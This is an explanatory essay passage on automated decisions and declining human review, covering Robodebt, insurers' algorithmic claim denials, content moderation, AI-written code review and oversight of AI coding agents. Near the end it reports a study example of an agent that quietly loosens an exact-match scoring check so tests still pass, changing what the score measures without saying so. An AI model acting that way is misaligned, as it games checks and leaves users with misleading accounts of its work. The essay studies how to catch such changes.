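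The state stopped the automatic fraud decisions long before it settled, which protected later claimants. But the settlement did not receive final approval until January 2024, more than ten years after the state began using MiDAS to accuse people of fraud.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a simpler mistake on a much larger scale. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the system spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while claiming benefits.

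Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. While claiming, she correctly reported no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits, and would generate a demand for repayment.

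According to the Royal Commission findings reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand before Robodebt, while the new scheme applied income averaging automatically whenever someone did not supply other information that the department accepted. Officials had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that the average matched their real income. The scheme's predicted savings depended on reducing human involvement and preferably removing it.

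The department first sent people a letter asking them to check their income, so in principle they could prevent a false debt. But this left the review to the people with the least help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. When someone did not reply, the system used their average income, although a missing reply does not show how much they earned in a particular fortnight.

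The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. It also took money from tax refunds, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

People who appealed exposed the fault. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued until 2019. The reviewers were right and could correct each appellant's debt, but nobody who could change the formula for everyone else acted on their findings.

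The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the agencies identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions, which would let claimants' lawyers see the same pattern, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems. A benefits office could do much of this with a monthly list of successful appeals, grouped by the rule each one challenged.

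In the first robodebt settlement, in 2020, the Australian government agreed to return more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The public inquiry then uncovered evidence the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and the claimants appealed against the settlement. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, as Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports.

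About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That averages A$3,800 each before deductions such as the litigation funder's commission. The Federal Court's notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid a debt based wholly on averaging. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for personal injury, but those payments are not due to start until mid-2028. Some of the harm cannot be remedied, as TRT World reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

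### What benefits agencies do now

The Royal Commission also recommended a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms so that experts could examine them, and a public body with the power to audit automated decisions. The agency would not collect a debt while the person was disputing it, unless the law expressly allowed collection. This hold would protect only people who dispute their debts.

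A legal requirement for human oversight has not guaranteed it. In 2022, Australia introduced laws meant to stop jobseekers' payments from being cancelled automatically without a person considering their circumstances. The ombudsman later found that a system had cancelled 964 payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*. The cause was an IT error. An agency could check for such failures each month by matching every cancellation to a named official's decision, which would take far less time than rereading the files.

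HMRC gives claimants a month's notice before it suspends Child Benefit. This is kinder than stopping the money first, but failing to reply still counts against the claimant, as it did under Robodebt. An agency could estimate how many of the people who don't reply are entitled to the money by telephoning a random sample of them.

### Health insurance and the 1.2-second review

An American health insurer can refuse to cover a treatment in advance, which is called denying prior authorisation, or refuse to pay the bill afterwards. A patient who is denied authorisation may go without care. If the insurer refuses the bill, the patient or the hospital has to pay for care already given.

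ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches.

Cigna called the software a simple sorting tool and said it did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already been treated. This addresses a complaint about delayed treatment but not one about the quality of review. A doctor's signature adds little when a rule is so clear that nothing in the patient's file could change the decision, and in other cases 1.2 seconds is too short for the doctor to check the file.

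Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover many older Americans. In 2023, their insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation and refused 3.2 million in full or in part, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore changed just under 10% of refusals, or about 306,000.

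Appeals were even rarer in plans sold through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials appealed. Neither set of figures separates decisions that began with an algorithm from those that staff made without one. Many denials also result from missing paperwork, which an appeal can supply, so a denial that was later overturned may have been reasonable given the information available at the time.

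Reversal rates on appeal are easy to mistake for error rates. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families of patients alleged that UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, was wrong about 90% of the time. They based this on the reversal of more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed. That figure covers only appealed refusals, so it does not measure how often the tool was wrong overall. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

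Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified clinician to make any health insurance refusal based on medical necessity. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation to refuse. These clinicians work for companies that earn a share of the money saved by refusals. The Cigna doctors were also licensed, so a license does not guarantee careful review. To find out whether the clinicians in the pilot catch errors, Medicare would need to have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

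### Removing posts first

Large platforms have too many posts for people to approve each removal, so they let software remove a post and wait for the user to object.

Content moderation produces many mistakes even when removals are a small share of all posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. At that rate, every million removals would include 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes.

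Meta responded by restoring posts and changing the system. It said it would keep searching automatically for illegal content and serious violations, wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations, and require more confidence before removing a post. With the higher threshold, Meta will also leave up some harmful posts that it would have removed before.

When YouTube's reviewers went home because of the pandemic in 2020, the company let software remove more videos without a person checking them first. It removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Such a large rise in a single quarter, just after the reviewers left, is good evidence that the software was removing more videos by mistake. These percentages are not error rates, however, because users appealed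 fewer than 3% of removals.

The European Commission reported that the outside dispute bodies certified under the Digital Services Act handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

An overturn rate can combine two different results. A dispute body may examine the post and conclude that the platform misapplied its rules. If the platform never sends the post, a body such as Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, can decide for the user by default. Suppose a body closes 1,000 disputes, 500 of them by default, and finds for the user in 250 of the 500 it examines. It has overturned 75% of the disputed decisions but only 50% of those it could examine.

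For improving the software, a decision on the merits is a fairly reliable label for the post, but a default decision shows only that the platform did not cooperate. A model trained to treat default decisions as proof that posts were acceptable could learn to leave up posts that break the rules.

### Code review when output doubles

Software development offers an unusually clear example of review both before and after a change takes effect. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague reads it before the team merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier code. Reverting is usually quick, but it can't undo a leak of customer data.

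*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this arrangement at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

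Reviewers did not keep up with the increase in code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

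These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the percentages and the growth figure start from the same months, then for every 100 earlier pull requests there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a person also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before while covering a smaller share of the code.

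The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change nevertheless fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written work soon after merging it. In the next one or two weeks, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

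A steady revert rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and chooses that way of dealing with it:

**share reverted = share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that the team reverts**

Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the team notices 20 and reverts 10, for a revert rate of 1%. Later, 80 of 1,000 are faulty, but with less human review the team again notices 20 and reverts 10. The revert rate is still 1%, although the number of unnoticed faults has tripled from 20 to 60. He and colleagues could not tell whether anything like this happened, because they had no record of defects or outages and no measure of how hard the code had become to maintain.

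A flat revert rate can also hide a rise in the number of reverts. If the volume of changes triples, the team has three times as many faulty ones to undo. To find out whether less review is safe, a company could ask experienced developers to examine a random sample of merged changes, similar to the benefits office's audits.

Review has similarly declined in public code projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI.

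By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Some of this drop may reflect longer changes rather than less careful reading, since a reviewer can make the same three comments on 500 lines as on 200. Developers do not always leave a trace of using AI, so the other changes probably include some AI-written code.

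A correction can improve later code even if nobody retrains the AI tool. When a team finds a fault, it can add an automatic test that fails if the fault returns. The test will then check every future change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. If the team reverts the faulty change without adding a test, the tool can propose the same mistake again.

### From approving each action to inspecting the record

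To complete one task, an AI agent that writes software may run dozens of commands, such as those for reading files, editing code and installing other programs. If a person has to approve each command, the agent spends much of its time waiting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives usage data for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

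Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which people interrupt more regardless of experience.

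Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Of the nearly one million actions sampled, 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made these classifications without access to checks that took place outside the data.

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests to run individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. The high approval rate does not prove that people were rubber-stamping, since most commands are harmless. People may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% is not an error rate.

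The contrast suggests that a person's judgement is more useful for reviewing a plan than for approving each command. A plan describes in a few paragraphs what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. A single command may be hard to understand without knowing what came before it, and after dozens of requests, each looks much like the last. An organisation whose reviewers have limited attention might therefore have them review plans in advance and approve individual actions only when those are hard to undo.

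In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests for permission to run commands switched off. That August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check allows or blocks an action, and after three blocks in a row the permission requests resume. Software now reviews most actions first, and the user sees the exceptions and the finished work.

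A reviewer inspecting finished work has to find the few decisions that matter in a long record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to count an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, but instead accepts answers with a similar meaning. The program runs and passes the existing tests, so a reviewer who checked only for crashes would miss that the final score no longer measures what the user asked for.

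Sun and colleagues tested whether AI models could point users to such decisions. They made 500 substitutions of this kind in software projects that each changed the program's documented behaviour without failing the existing tests. They also took 100 real sessions between people and coding agents, cut each one off before the user responded, and asked the models to find any decision the user should check. Grouping the record by activity, with links to the original evidence, helped in most tests, but none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure for the real sessions.

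That test also depends on what users noticed. The researchers identified the important decisions from sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. A tool that learned from such objections could become good at finding the mistakes people already catch but still miss the ones they overlook. To test for those, someone would have to read a random sample of records from sessions in which nobody complained.
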